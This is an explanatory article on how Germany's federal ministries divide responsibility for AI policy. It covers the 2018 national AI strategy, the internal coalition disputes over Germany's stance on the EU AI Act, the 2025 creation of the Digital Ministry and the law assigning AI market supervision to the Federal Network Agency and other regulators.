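# How Germany's federal ministries divide responsibility for AI policy

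## Who was responsible for AI in the German government before 2025?

Several German federal ministries share responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI), which has never had a ministry of its own. From 2018 the Research, Economics and Labour Ministries jointly ran the national AI strategy. The Economics and Justice Ministries led Germany's work on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, while the Interior Ministry was responsible for cybersecurity. A new Digital Ministry took over part of this work in May 2025. The Research Ministry was abbreviated BMBF until May 2025. The Economics Ministry was abbreviated BMWi until 2021 and then BMWK until May 2025.

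### How the ministries share out work

The arrangement follows from Article 65 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The chancellor sets general policy guidelines, each minister runs their own ministry independently within them, and the cabinet decides when ministers disagree. The ministers' independence is called the departmental principle (*Ressortprinzip*). In practice, it is the best protected part of the article, and chancellors tend to use their power to set guidelines only when they need to.

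The chancellor controls how many ministries there are and what each one covers. This is done by organisational decree, which usually follows an election and puts the coalition parties' agreement into legal form. Chancellors issued 45 of these decrees between 1951 and about 2020, and a later one created the Digital Ministry. Because each party bargains for its ministries, the boundaries between them reflect the need to share power among the parties as well as subject matter.

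When a subject falls under several ministries, one of them normally takes lead responsibility (*Federführung*). It drafts the text, collects the other ministries' comments and is responsible for the result. The lead usually goes to the ministry with the largest stake, and the cabinet settles disputes over which ministry leads. The detailed rules are in the *Gemeinsame Geschäftsordnung der Bundesministerien*, the federal ministries' joint rules of procedure. Under section 19, in an edition from about 2011, a lead ministry may not make generally binding decisions that need other ministries' agreement while they still disagree. If the ministers cannot settle the matter in person, section 22 requires the lead ministry to present the dispute and the competing solutions to the cabinet.

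Every affected ministry therefore has something close to a veto. As a result, officials usually check a draft for damage to their own remit, and few look for the best joint solution, which would take more time and trust. Political scientists call this "negative coordination".

The Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt) arbitrates between ministries. It has "mirror units", small teams that each follow a ministry's work, comment on its drafts and try to resolve conflicts before the cabinet meets. They cannot give the ministry orders, and many of their staff are on loan from it. Conflicts they cannot resolve go to a meeting of state secretaries, the ministries' top officials, led by the head of the Chancellery. AI does not fit neatly into this structure. On the Chancellery's organisation chart of June 2026, one unit combines AI with the defence industry and digital infrastructure, another coordinates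 EU digital policy, and a third handles domestic digital policy.

### When two ministries disagree about an EU proposal

When the European Commission proposes a directive, the lead ministry drafts a German position and circulates it. Ministries may disagree, for example, if the Labour Ministry welcomes the directive but the Finance Ministry thinks it too costly for business. According to *European policy coordination of the German Federal Government* (2025), a guide from the European Movement Germany (EBD), the ministries' heads of European affairs discuss such disputes first, then a monthly committee of state secretaries, and finally the cabinet and the chancellor.

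Coreper, the committee of national ambassadors in Brussels, prepares ministers' votes in the Council of the EU. The Economics Ministry issues instructions to Germany's diplomats for Coreper I, which covers telecommunications, competitiveness and employment, among other fields. The Foreign Office mostly does so for Coreper II. The Economics Ministry is therefore involved in many files that another ministry leads.

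If neither side gives way, there is no common position, and coalition agreements usually provide that the German minister then abstains. Wimmel explains in *„The German Vote“ im Rat der Europäischen Union* that abstaining works like voting against. Most EU laws need the support of 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population, and an abstaining country adds nothing to either count. Germany alone had 18.72 percent of the population in March 2024. If it abstains, a law can pass only if the other countries withholding support represent at most 16.28 percent.

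Disagreement within the governing coalition led Germany to abstain on the Supply Chain Directive, which makes large companies check their suppliers for abuses. The coalition consisted of the Social Democrats (SPD), who held the labour ministry, the Free Democrats (FDP), who held the finance ministry, and the Greens. The FDP refused its consent before a vote planned for February 2024, and the Council postponed the vote because a German abstention would probably have blocked the directive. After changes to the draft, Italy dropped its resistance and the directive passed, although Germany still abstained. Table.Media's *German Vote* (2024) names the Platform Work Directive and the Forced Labour Regulation as further cases from the same coalition.

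The Chancellery, which arbitrates between ministries, can also block agreement itself. Wettengel (2018) reported in *Germany abstains in vote on CO₂ limits for trucks in European Council* that Germany abstained in December 2018 because the Chancellery rejected a compromise that the environment minister wanted to accept.

Officials in Brussels call such abstentions the "German vote", a label that exaggerates a little, since Wimmel examined all qualified-majority votes from 2010 to 2023 and found that Poland, Hungary and above all the United Kingdom ended up in the minority more often. But Germany still did surprisingly badly for a country with the largest voting weight and consistently pro-European governments, which should rarely lose. The vote counts can't be used to distinguish disputes between ministries from disputes between parties, and the two are often the same because parties hold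 ministries. The abstentions also continued after that coalition ended. Ifri (2026), a French think tank, still saw tactical abstentions and rivalries between ministries under Chancellor Friedrich Merz, despite new coordination mechanisms in Berlin.

### The AI strategy and its three ministries

The Research, Economics and Labour Ministries wrote the national AI strategy together after an online consultation, and the cabinet adopted it on 15 November 2018. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) includes measures in all three ministries' fields. For research, the government planned at least 100 new AI professorships and a network of at least twelve research centres and application hubs. For business, it planned "AI trainers" who would contact at least 1,000 companies a year. For the workplace, it promised to fund in-company trials and to safeguard the rights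 of works councils, the elected staff bodies in German firms, when employers introduce AI. The whole strategy focused on "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve specific problems, rather than ones that match or exceed human intellect.

The December 2020 update kept the structure and added pandemic control, the environment and climate, and European and international networking as priorities. The German Federal Government (2020) also reported that only about six percent of surveyed companies used AI. By then, the Labour Ministry's in-house think tank was running an AI Observatory, which the government had set up to develop indicators of how AI affects work and society.

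The Research Ministry built up AI research. It funds six AI competence centres, five of them at universities, which have had permanent funding since July 2022, with up to €50 million a year from the federal government. Germany met its target for AI professorships early, reaching 100 in 2022 and 150 by 2023. The Economics Ministry promoted AI adoption through its AI Innovation Competition and more than 20 advice hubs for smaller companies, where about 100 AI trainers now work. The Labour Ministry funded places where companies could try out AI with their staff and, from 2023, regional "Hubs for Tomorrow" that offer guidance and training.

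Programme budgets are on record in the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A selection shows how close together the ministries worked:

| Ministry | Programme | Purpose | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI for SMEs grants, from 2020 | Research projects led by smaller companies | €81 million |
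| Research | AI service centres, from 2022 | Computing power and support, mainly for smaller companies and universities | €64.7 million |
| Economics | AI Innovation Competition, 2019–25 | 26 research and development projects | €280 million |
| Labour | Company learning spaces, 2019–24 | Trials of AI in smaller companies' daily work | €17 million |
| Labour | Hubs for Tomorrow, 2023–26 | Guidance and training for smaller companies | €125 million, including European and state money |
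| Transport and Digital | MISSION KI | Voluntary quality standard; help for start-ups and smaller companies | Not reported |

All four ministries offered help to smaller companies, so no single ministry could describe everything the federal government was doing for a small manufacturer that wanted to use AI. This overlap does not prove waste, because the ministries offered different kinds of help, and a research grant cannot replace staff training.

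### The money

The government first planned €3 billion for the strategy up to 2025, and in June 2020 the coalition added €2 billion from its economic stimulus package. Of the announced €5 billion, €3.5 billion went to the ministries, according to the OECD, and €3.38 billion of that had gone to specific projects by June 2024. There is no published breakdown by ministry or area.

That gap makes it hard to tell which ministry counted most, because the available figures do not show each ministry's share of the budget. The Research Ministry planned to invest more than €1.6 billion in AI in the legislative period that began in 2021. This cannot be read as a share of the strategy's €3.5 billion, because the strategy's funding began in 2019 and the ministry's figure covers its AI investment in general. Sums for single programmes do not help much either, since some include European and state funds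 and others are missing.

Even a complete table would leave out much of the ministries' influence, because a ministry can lead on a law without having a funding programme. The Justice Ministry, for example, shared the lead on the AI Act but was not one of the three ministries that ran the AI strategy.

### The Research Ministry's own update

On 7 November 2023 the Research Ministry (BMBF) launched an AI Action Plan with 11 fields of action. *Artificial Intelligence*, the ministry's overview of its AI policy, describes the plan as the BMBF's update to the existing national strategy. The plan covers what the ministry had started and what it intended to do next, such as more computing capacity, more skilled staff and closer European cooperation in research. The Economics and Labour Ministries' parts of the strategy did not change. All three ministries evaluated the joint strategy in 2023–24,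 at about the time the BMBF issued its own revision.

The departmental principle allowed the Research Ministry (BMBF) to take a public position on AI regulation, although other ministries led on it. The BMBF described itself as working to "defend AI applications against European overregulation".

### The ministries outside the trio

The Interior Ministry oversees the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority, whose work later extended to AI models. The ministry was also heavily involved in the government's own computer systems. It and the Justice Ministry check whether draft laws comply with the constitution.

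The Justice Ministry has a wider reach than its size suggests, because every government bill must pass its legal review before it goes to the cabinet. The ministry also wrote 18.1 percent of the 547 bills that the government sent to parliament between 2013 and 2017, more than any other ministry.

From 2021 the Transport and Digital Ministry (BMDV) also worked on AI, but the same three ministries remained responsible for the AI strategy. The BMDV's main AI programme was MISSION KI, which developed and tested a voluntary quality standard for AI systems, particularly low-risk ones. A company interested in trustworthy AI could therefore deal with the BMDV about the voluntary standard and with the Economics and Justice Ministries about the binding law.

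### How well coordination worked

The three strategy ministries invited the OECD to compare Germany's AI sector with those of other countries. Its 2024 review draws on statistics and interviews with people from the field. The OECD judged governance "partly fragmented". In the public sector it found unclear roles, separate rules in each ministry for using AI, no centralised approach and a risk of duplicated work, though it did not count any cases of duplication. Separate bodies were responsible for the data and digital infrastructure strategies, and none had authority to coordinate the others. The OECD recommended commitment from the top, meaning the Chancellery. Much of this concerns how the state uses AI, which is narrower than AI policy. A later OECD country note found that the strategy lacked a detailed roadmap with steps and timelines, that it had few measurable targets, and that each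 ministry monitored its own measures.

In *Anspruchssenkung, Verinselung und Gremienvervielfältigung* (roughly, "lowered ambitions, islands and multiplying committees"), the sociologist Kühl (2025) studies federal digital projects in general, using 45 interviews with staff of seven federal ministries, the Chancellery, parliament, subordinate agencies and other federal bodies. Interviewees were recruited by recommendation, starting with the state secretaries of three ministries that coordinate digital policy. The interviews are good evidence of how officials experience coordination, but weaker evidence of how often it fails.

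Kühl found that the outcome depends on the kind of task. Funding programmes run smoothly because a ministry can give them to a single unit, an "island" that has little need to consult anyone. Once parliament has assigned the money, one official can manage a programme worth tens of millions of euros. Kühl lists AI service centres, which the Research Ministry funded, among the projects that suit this format. But the effects are hard to prove, so officials judge success by whether the money is paid out correctly and on time. On this account, the €3.38 billion that had reached projects by June 2024 shows that the islands worked, but it is little evidence of whether the strategy succeeded.

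Coordination was least successful on common technical standards for the ministries' own systems. Delegates to the joint committees often acted as "doorkeepers" for their own ministries, and many initiatives petered out. The usual response was to set up another committee, which Kühl thinks makes coordination harder and leaves everyone with less power over the individual ministries. The stronger centre that the OECD recommends would therefore help only if it could overrule a ministry, and the departmental principle stands in the way of that.

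Ministries cannot draft laws in isolation, because other ministries must co-sign them. Drafts tend to be cut down to what every ministry can accept, and Kühl saw no sign that digital laws differ from others in this. Ministries often start fighting earlier, over who gets the lead, because it brings influence over the text and public visibility for the minister. Some projects fail at that stage. When no ministry will give up an important file, two or three share the lead, as with the AI Act, and each brings in its own legal and budget staff. One interviewee said that this contradicts the idea of lead responsibility, and that ministries accept it because politics is not always logical.

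## How did the split between ministries affect Germany's position on the EU AI Act?

The AI Act is an EU regulation that bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses in fields like policing, education and recruitment. It also places duties on the developers of foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and that companies can adapt to many applications.

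The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. The two then negotiated with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues and reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. The member states' ambassadors in Coreper approved the text on 2 February 2024. A coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP governed Germany for all but the first months of this period.

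### Two lead ministries and a third in the Council

Under Chancellor Olaf Scholz's organisational decree of 8 December 2021, the Economics Ministry under Robert Habeck (Greens) and the Justice Ministry under Marco Buschmann (FDP) shared the lead on the Act in the EU's negotiating bodies. But the Act was handled by the Council of telecommunications ministers, where the Transport and Digital Ministry under Volker Wissing (FDP) represented Germany. The Bundestag's *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (2024) gives the government's account that Wissing's ministry only presented a position the whole government had agreed.

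The CDU/CSU, the largest opposition group, claimed in its July 2023 Bundestag motion *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023) that the ministries shared the lead only officially and that the Transport and Digital Ministry was to conduct the real negotiations in Brussels. It saw this as a sign of disunity among the three governing parties and their ministries, and argued that this disunity had badly weakened Germany's influence.

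The evidence for the charge is thin. The CDU/CSU cited the same government answer that the official account relies on, and according to that answer, Wissing's ministry was to present an agreed position. No German ministry negotiated in the trilogues either. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary at the Economics Ministry, explained to parliament's digital committee that Spain, which held the Council presidency in late 2023, negotiated for all member states. At the same meeting (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung*, 2023), the CDU/CSU's Reinhard Brandl made almost the opposite complaint, that the Digital Minister had played no role in the Act. Wissing replied that the example was badly chosen, because he had proposed a code of conduct for AI developers in the G7, partly to prepare for the talks on the Act, and had spoken for Germany in the Telecommunications Council the week before.

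Wissing's influence seems to have come mostly from that G7 work. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), one of his officials had told the committee in November that the Economics and Justice Ministries led on the Act, while Wissing's ministry led on the G7 and G20. The G7 work overlapped with the Act because Germany later wanted to base the EU's treatment of foundation models on the G7 principles.

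When the Council adopted its position in December 2022, Germany voted in favour but attached a formal statement, the Council of the EU's *Erklärung Deutschlands* (2022), reserving the right to seek improvements. In August 2023, two months into the trilogues, the government still had no agreed view on several points. Asked about copyright and emotion recognition, it said that coordination was continuing, according to the Bundestag's *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung* (2023). That looks like the slow bargaining expected when every affected ministry has to agree, though the government may also have been reluctant to commit itself publicly during the talks.

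### Biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric Surveillance in Publicly Accessible Spaces* (2022), an open letter of 8 November on behalf of 24 civil society organisations, reminded the government that its coalition agreement called for an EU-wide ban on its use in public spaces. The civil rights group Digitalcourage obtained a German position paper for the Council with the same date. Basic Thinking's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023) reported that the government argued for exceptions in this paper, contrary to the coalition agreement.

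The government wanted EU law to ban real-time biometric identification but not retrospective identification, which police might use when they evaluate evidence. It denied that this broke the coalition agreement, which rejects biometric recording "for surveillance purposes", and pointed out that German authorities would still need a constitutional basis in national law.

The boundary between real-time and retrospective identification was hard to defend in committee. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left Party asked whether footage counted as retrospective after half a minute. Malte Büttner of the Justice Ministry answered that real time ends when the recording is complete, and that searching for one suspect differs from identifying everyone in view. Domscheit-Berg objected that police could store footage of every demonstration and search it the next day. Armand Zorn of the governing SPD also pressed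 for a clearer legal line and asked whether a judge would have to approve such searches.

The government was united against its critics on this point. The Green-led Economics Ministry and the FDP-led Justice Ministry gave the committee the same answer. The Interior Ministry, then led by the SPD, also had an interest because some AI projects in its police IT programme P20 would probably count as high-risk. It may have wanted the exception for retrospective searches, but the government presented that exception as a common position and did not attribute it to any one ministry.

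Germany did not get its ban on real-time identification. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the Justice Ministry told the committee in December that a strict ban had no majority in the Council. Most governments disagreed with Germany, including France, which worried about security at the 2024 Olympic Games. The deal prohibits real-time identification in principle but lets police use it, with a judge's approval, to find a specific person in cases of serious crime. Member states may set stricter rules.

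### AI at work and in research

Emotion recognition was the main workplace issue. The government had no agreed position on it in August 2023, but by December both lead ministries welcomed the ban on using it at work and in education. Meyer-Cabri called the ban especially important to the Justice Ministry.

The open disagreements were between parties in parliament. Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP wanted to extend the ban to more areas. The CDU/CSU wanted to remove targeted job advertising from the high-risk list to leave room for new ways of recruiting. Domscheit-Berg rejected this because such systems had already shown risks of discrimination. The Labour Ministry took no part in these exchanges, and there is no sign of a dispute between it and the lead ministries.

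The Research Ministry (BMBF) played no visible part either. In the two committee debates, speakers from the Economics, Justice, and Transport and Digital Ministries addressed the Act, and in December the committee postponed its item on the AI Action Plan. The exemption for research and development mattered a great deal to the BMBF's field, but Brantner of the Economics Ministry was the one who presented it as a German priority. The BMBF may well have pushed for it internally, given its public stand against "overregulation".

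### The joint paper of November 2023

The Commission's original proposal had no rules for foundation models. Successive Council presidencies added rules for "general-purpose AI", and in June 2023 the Parliament added duties for all foundation models to its version of the Act (Kohn and van Neerven, *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, 2023). In August the German government said only that it did not regard such models as high-risk, because they have no specific purpose, and that it was still examining the question.

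After a trilogue on 24 October, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Spain circulated a draft on 5 November. Four days later, Germany, France and Italy opposed it in the Council's telecommunications working group, and the Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early.

The economics ministers of France, Germany and Italy had agreed in Rome to work out a common position. The German government then coordinated the paper internally, and Meyer-Cabri insisted that it came from the whole government, not one ministry. Wissing defended the idea publicly, telling Reuters, "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology", as quoted in The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

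The three governments circulated their paper on 18 November. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) quotes its central proposal, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which would apply in place of statutory rules for an interim period. Developers would publish model cards, short data sheets on a model's capabilities, limits and purpose. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that the cards would include the results of bias studies. A European body would write guidelines, review the use of the cards and make suspected breaches public. There would be no sanctions at first, and later only after repeated breaches. Although the proposal called self-regulation "mandatory", the code would bind only companies that had signed it.

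The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, and that rules for the models themselves would therefore contradict the Act's risk-based approach. They also worried that an earlier idea of binding only the large, mainly American providers to a code might make customers trust smaller European developers less.

AI experts objected at once, warning the German government in a letter of 28 November that people would regard an Act weakened in this way as a "historic failure". Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, argued that the plan amounted to lofty principles without outside checks or sanctions. It would also shift the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest developers to the thousands of smaller companies and public agencies that use their models.

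The first objection is slightly overstated, because the paper did provide for a supervisory body and later sanctions. The second is stronger, because a company that adapts someone else's model depends on the developer for information about it. By December, Brantner herself was defending transparency duties, arguing that smaller companies need this information to build their own products. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, had already said that leaving the issue to a future body and later legal acts was not "the desired scenario".

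Kohn and van Neerven's chronology and the December report to the digital committee make it possible to compare the competing texts:

| Text | Models covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Obligations regardless of risk category |
| Spanish draft, 5 November | All, with stricter rules for the most powerful | Technical documentation and proof of copyright compliance; for the most powerful also registration, risk assessment and audits |
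| Joint paper, 18 November | Models whose developers sign a code | Model cards; no sanctions at first |
| Commission compromise, 19 November | All, with stricter rules for systemic risk | Model cards and non-binding codes of practice; extra monitoring for systemic risk |
| Political agreement, 8 December | All, with stricter rules for systemic risk | Transparency duties, with codes of practice that standards can later replace; extra rules for systemic risk |

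The final Act therefore contains legal requirements for the models themselves, which the three governments had tried to prevent. Its upper tier starts at 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used to train a model. Brantner had heard that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini would exceed this threshold. The threshold can change, and other criteria, such as the number of users, can also count.

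Brandl thought that most of the joint paper had not made it into the result. Brantner disagreed, saying that the rules for less powerful models were exactly what Germany had proposed. Brandl has the better case on the main point. The tiers were already in the Spanish draft, and the Parliament had given up its uniform rules in October, before the paper existed. The three governments can more plausibly take credit for the codes of practice and for a softer text overall, since both were in the Commission's compromise. The compromise came only a day after the paper, but the Commission had known of the governments' objections since at least 9 November.

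The CDU/CSU was not satisfied either. Its digital policy specialist Thomas Jarzombek called the deal the "worst of both worlds", saying it meant too much surveillance and too much bureaucracy for foundation models. But the group's motion in July had proposed documentation duties only for very large developers, which is closer to the deal's tiered rules than to the government's paper.

### The January 2024 deadlock

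In December, officials had seen only parts of the agreed text. Brantner was cautiously positive, saying the government had feared worse and calling the Economics Ministry's cooperation with the Justice Ministry excellent. Wissing was more reserved and told the committee that his ministry would follow the result constructively "but not uncritically".

By late January Germany still had no position. On 29 January Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported that the SPD and the Greens supported the compromise, that the FDP and above all Wissing's ministry resisted it, and that the Chancellery had intervened. Other countries were waiting for Germany's decision. Without an agreement within the government, Germany would normally have abstained.

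Wissing gave way the next day. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported that the two lead ministries, Economics and Justice, then announced that Germany would vote yes in Coreper that Friday. It is unclear what Wissing got in return. *Germany breaks deadlock on AI Act as it backs 'acceptable compromise'* (Krupa and Clark, 2024) reports that Wissing claimed to have negotiated that compromise. Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024) quotes a promise to use "the maximum scope" in implementing the Act to avoid double regulation. The promise concerns how Germany would apply the Act and does not change its text.

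France resisted parts of the deal until the last days. Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news site Euractiv that Wissing had been isolated within the coalition and that Berlin's decision tipped the balance against Paris. On 2 February the ambassadors approved the Act unanimously. In a statement from the BMWK (2024), Habeck said that the balancing act between AI's potential and its risks had succeeded. Marvi and Zorn (2024), the SPD's negotiators in parliament, expressed relief in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act*.

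### Did the split between ministries cause this?

The January dispute seems to have been mainly between parties, with the SPD and the Greens opposing the FDP. A single lead ministry would not have removed it. The FDP held up the Supply Chain Directive in the same weeks, and that had nothing to do with who was responsible for digital policy. But party does not explain everything. Officials at the FDP-led Justice Ministry had helped negotiate Germany's position and spoke well of the result in December, while the most open resistance came from an FDP ministry that did not share the lead. A ministry is probably more willing to defend a text it is responsible for.

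The Greens' Economics Ministry and the FDP's Transport and Digital Ministry both backed the joint paper, so party differences do not explain it. Kohn, van Neerven and Bareis attribute it to pressure from two AI developers, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also suspected the governments of protecting national champions. When a member of the digital committee raised this, Anna Christmann of the Economics Ministry did not directly deny it, replying that Germany wanted the best conditions for companies developing AI models in Europe.

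The companies' interests and the timing fit the lobbying explanation, but neither article documents what the companies told German ministries, and the spending figures Bareis cites are for lobbying the EU institutions, largely by American firms. Lobbying also does not explain the deadlock in January well. The KI Bundesverband (2024), Germany's AI industry association, disliked the Act's definition of AI but warned on 26 January that letting the Act fail might do more damage. Bitkom (2024), the main digital industry association, welcomed the end of the deadlock because companies needed legal certainty.

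Germany's split between ministries cannot have been necessary for its position, because France and Italy signed the same paper although they organise their governments differently. For Germany and France at least, a shared wish to protect domestic developers is a simpler explanation. The split may still have influenced where the idea started. It came out of a meeting of economics ministers, whose job includes promoting industry, and the Justice Ministry on its own might not have taken the same approach.

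The CDU/CSU's claim that disunity weakened Germany in Brussels is harder to support. Germany was united on real-time biometric identification but still lost, because most other governments wanted exceptions. It was also united behind the joint paper, which had some effect. The split most clearly caused delay. A minister who did not share the lead could still hold up the government's decision. Germany settled its vote only three days before the ambassadors met, after the Chancellery had stepped in.

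## What changed when the Digital Ministry was created in 2025?

Chancellor Friedrich Merz created the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS), or Digital Ministry, on 6 May 2025, the day his coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD took office. Its first minister is Karsten Wildberger (CDU). The ministry took over the lead on the AI Act and wrote the German law that enforces it. Other ministries kept or gained AI tasks.

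### What the decree moved

Merz's decree took effect immediately and appeared in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, as *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (2025). It mentions AI only once, in the clause on the AI Act. Broader headings such as "digital policy" cover all other AI work, whether it moved or stayed where it was.

| Task | Before | Since 6 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead on implementing the AI Act in Germany | Justice Ministry, with the Economics Ministry | Digital Ministry |
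| Basic questions of digital policy | Chancellery | Digital Ministry |
| Digital and data policy, digital infrastructure | Transport and Digital Ministry | Digital Ministry |
| Digital policy, digital economy, law on data use | Economics Ministry | Digital Ministry |
| The federal administration's IT and cybersecurity | Interior Ministry | Digital Ministry |
| Development of digital technologies, High-Tech Agenda, gigafactories, SPRIND | Economics Ministry | Research Ministry |
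| School and vocational education, lifelong learning | Research Ministry | Education and Family Ministry |
| BSI | Interior Ministry | Interior Ministry (not in the decree) |
| AI at work | Labour Ministry | Labour Ministry (not in the decree) |
| National AI strategy of 2018 | Research, Economics and Labour Ministries | No new lead (not in the decree) |

The Digital Ministry is now the only lead ministry for the AI Act. The decree transfers the European side of each task along with the task itself, so the ministry also negotiates changes to the Act in Brussels. The Justice and Economics Ministries previously shared the lead, but the decree's clause on the Act names only the Justice Ministry. The Economics Ministry's half presumably moved with the rest of its digital policy.

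The Research Ministry, now abbreviated BMFTR, gained the tasks closest to building AI: gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training AI models; SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation; and the High-Tech Agenda, the government's programme for key technologies, including AI. Its responsibilities are not sharply separated from those of the Digital Ministry, whose organisation chart of 1 May 2026 shows separate units for AI, for promoting digital technologies and for computing infrastructure (BMDS, 2026), so a start-up looking for computing power could still have reason to contact both ministries.

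Responsibility for cybersecurity is also split. The BSI remained under the Interior Ministry. GUTcert's *Neues Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Staatsmodernisierung (BMDS)* calls this remarkable, since the Digital Ministry is now responsible for cybersecurity within the federal administration. The Digital Ministry's chart lists the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, as the federal government's chief information security officer, so she runs an Interior Ministry authority while holding a function in the Digital Ministry.

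The decree also requires the Digital Ministry's consent for all major IT spending in the direct federal administration, which would include large purchases of AI systems. This brings the government closer to having a centre that can overrule individual ministries than the old coordinating committees did. But defence, the foreign intelligence service, the tax administration and the Interior Ministry's police and security work are exempt. The power also covers only what the state buys, so it does not help the ministry in disputes over AI regulation.

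### What the other ministries kept

The Labour Ministry lost none of its AI work. The Economics Ministry kept energy policy, general industrial policy and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, energy and other networks. The Digital Ministry supervises part of the agency's work, including its tasks under the AI Act. The Chancellery gave up responsibility for basic questions of digital policy, but its organisation chart still showed a digital policy unit in December 2025 (Bundeskanzleramt, 2025).

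The decree gave the Digital Ministry responsibility for the AI Act but not for the national AI strategy, so Bitkom (2025) is only partly right to list AI among the new ministry's subjects. Tasks that a decree leaves out normally stay where they are, so the Research and Labour Ministries kept their parts of the strategy. The Economics Ministry's part is less clear, because much of its work on AI in companies could count as "digital economy", which moved to the Digital Ministry. Who holds each part may matter less than who sets the next priorities, because the government had planned the strategy's funding only up to 2025. The Research Ministry can set priorities through the High-Tech Agenda and the Digital Ministry through digital policy, and neither has authority over the other.

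The decree was signed before the staff transfers were settled. In July 2025 the Greens asked which units and posts would move to the Digital Ministry, and which EU laws it would lead on alone or with other ministries. The ministry replied on 24 July, in the Bundesregierung's *Neuordnung der Digitalpolitik* (2025), that it was still negotiating with the ministries that had to give up the units and posts, and could not yet say. It did name the AI Act as a priority for the rest of the year. The EU's deadline for naming the German authorities under the Act was 2 August.

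### A law that came almost a year late

In 2024, after months of debate, the Economics and Justice Ministries agreed on a basic plan for enforcing the AI Act. The Federal Network Agency would be the central authority, and existing regulators would stay in charge of their own sectors. The Economics Ministry announced the agreement in a LinkedIn post, according to heise online's *AI regulation*. Volker Wissing, then Transport and Digital Minister, had already supported giving the Federal Network Agency the central role.

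The BMWK and BMJ followed this plan in their first draft of the law, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*. It included 129 new posts at the agency by 2027. The coalition collapsed in November 2024, before the draft could become a government bill. The new government had to start again, and the Digital Ministry finished its own draft on 11 September 2025.

The cabinet approved a bill to implement the EU's AI Act on 11 February 2026. Two days later Merz sent it to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, as especially urgent. In the covering letter to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), he warned that the EU might open infringement proceedings and that companies needed to know which authority was responsible for them. The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June, and it was the first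 item on the Bundesrat's agenda of 10 July, according to Hamburg (2026). The law entered into force on 29 July, the Federal Network Agency announced (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It is abbreviated KI-MIG, and its German title refers to both market surveillance and the promotion of innovation.

Germany missed the 2 August 2025 deadline by 361 days. The early election was much of the reason there was no bill by the deadline. Merz's government took office less than three months before it, and the new ministry spent part of that time negotiating over its own staff.

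The election explains the rest of the delay less well. The Digital Ministry finished its draft only 40 days into the 361-day period. The cabinet took another 153 days to approve a bill, and the law took effect 168 days after that, by which time a single ministry had the lead.

Disagreement over money may explain some of the delay. In the first draft, the Economics and Justice Ministries wrote "x:y" in place of their shares of the agency's costs. The September draft from the BMDS (2025) still had a blank section on costs, with a note that the ministries were discussing it. The basic design was less controversial, since the 2026 bill kept the first draft's central agency, coordination centre and special chamber for police and justice systems. None of these documents shows that a particular ministry blocked the law. The EU's negotiations on changing the AI Act may also have slowed the bill in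 parliament, because the Bundestag adjusted it to their result shortly before the vote.

The number of new posts at the agency fell from 129 to 43 as the bill progressed, possibly because the bill left more of the work to others, especially the federal states. The states and municipalities bear about two thirds of the roughly €49 million a year that the law costs public administration.

### Who supervises which AI systems

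A market surveillance authority checks whether products comply with the law after they go on sale, and can order changes or take them off the market. The KI-MIG gives this role to the Federal Network Agency wherever it names nobody else. But it names quite a few others:

| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Most systems in hiring, education and critical infrastructure | Federal Network Agency |
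| AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | The authorities that already check those products |
| AI directly connected with regulated financial services | Federal Financial Supervisory Authority (BaFin), in most cases |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | State media authorities |
| High-risk systems in federal policing, border control and justice | Independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency |
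| AI that the federal states' own public bodies use | Authorities under state law |
| AI in the federal tax administration | Federal Network Agency, with the Finance Ministry's consent |

Suppose a company in Cologne sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act treats such software as high-risk, and since no other authority covers it, the Federal Network Agency is responsible. An applicant who suspects discrimination can complain to the agency, which must involve the data protection authorities if the case falls within their remit. If the software breaks the rules in other EU countries too, the agency informs the European Commission through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which belongs to the Labour Ministry. The BSI, which belongs to the Interior Ministry, may alert the agency to a suspected security flaw, and the agency then decides whether to act.

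The supervisor can change with the customer. If a state ministry uses the software to hire staff, that state's authority is responsible. At a bank, BaFin supervises software that assesses borrowers, but the Federal Network Agency probably supervises recruitment software, because hiring has no direct connection with a regulated financial service. The same product could therefore have one federal supervisor and up to 16 state ones, although states can hand the task to the agency. The company has some time because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but the agency can already check for prohibited practices.

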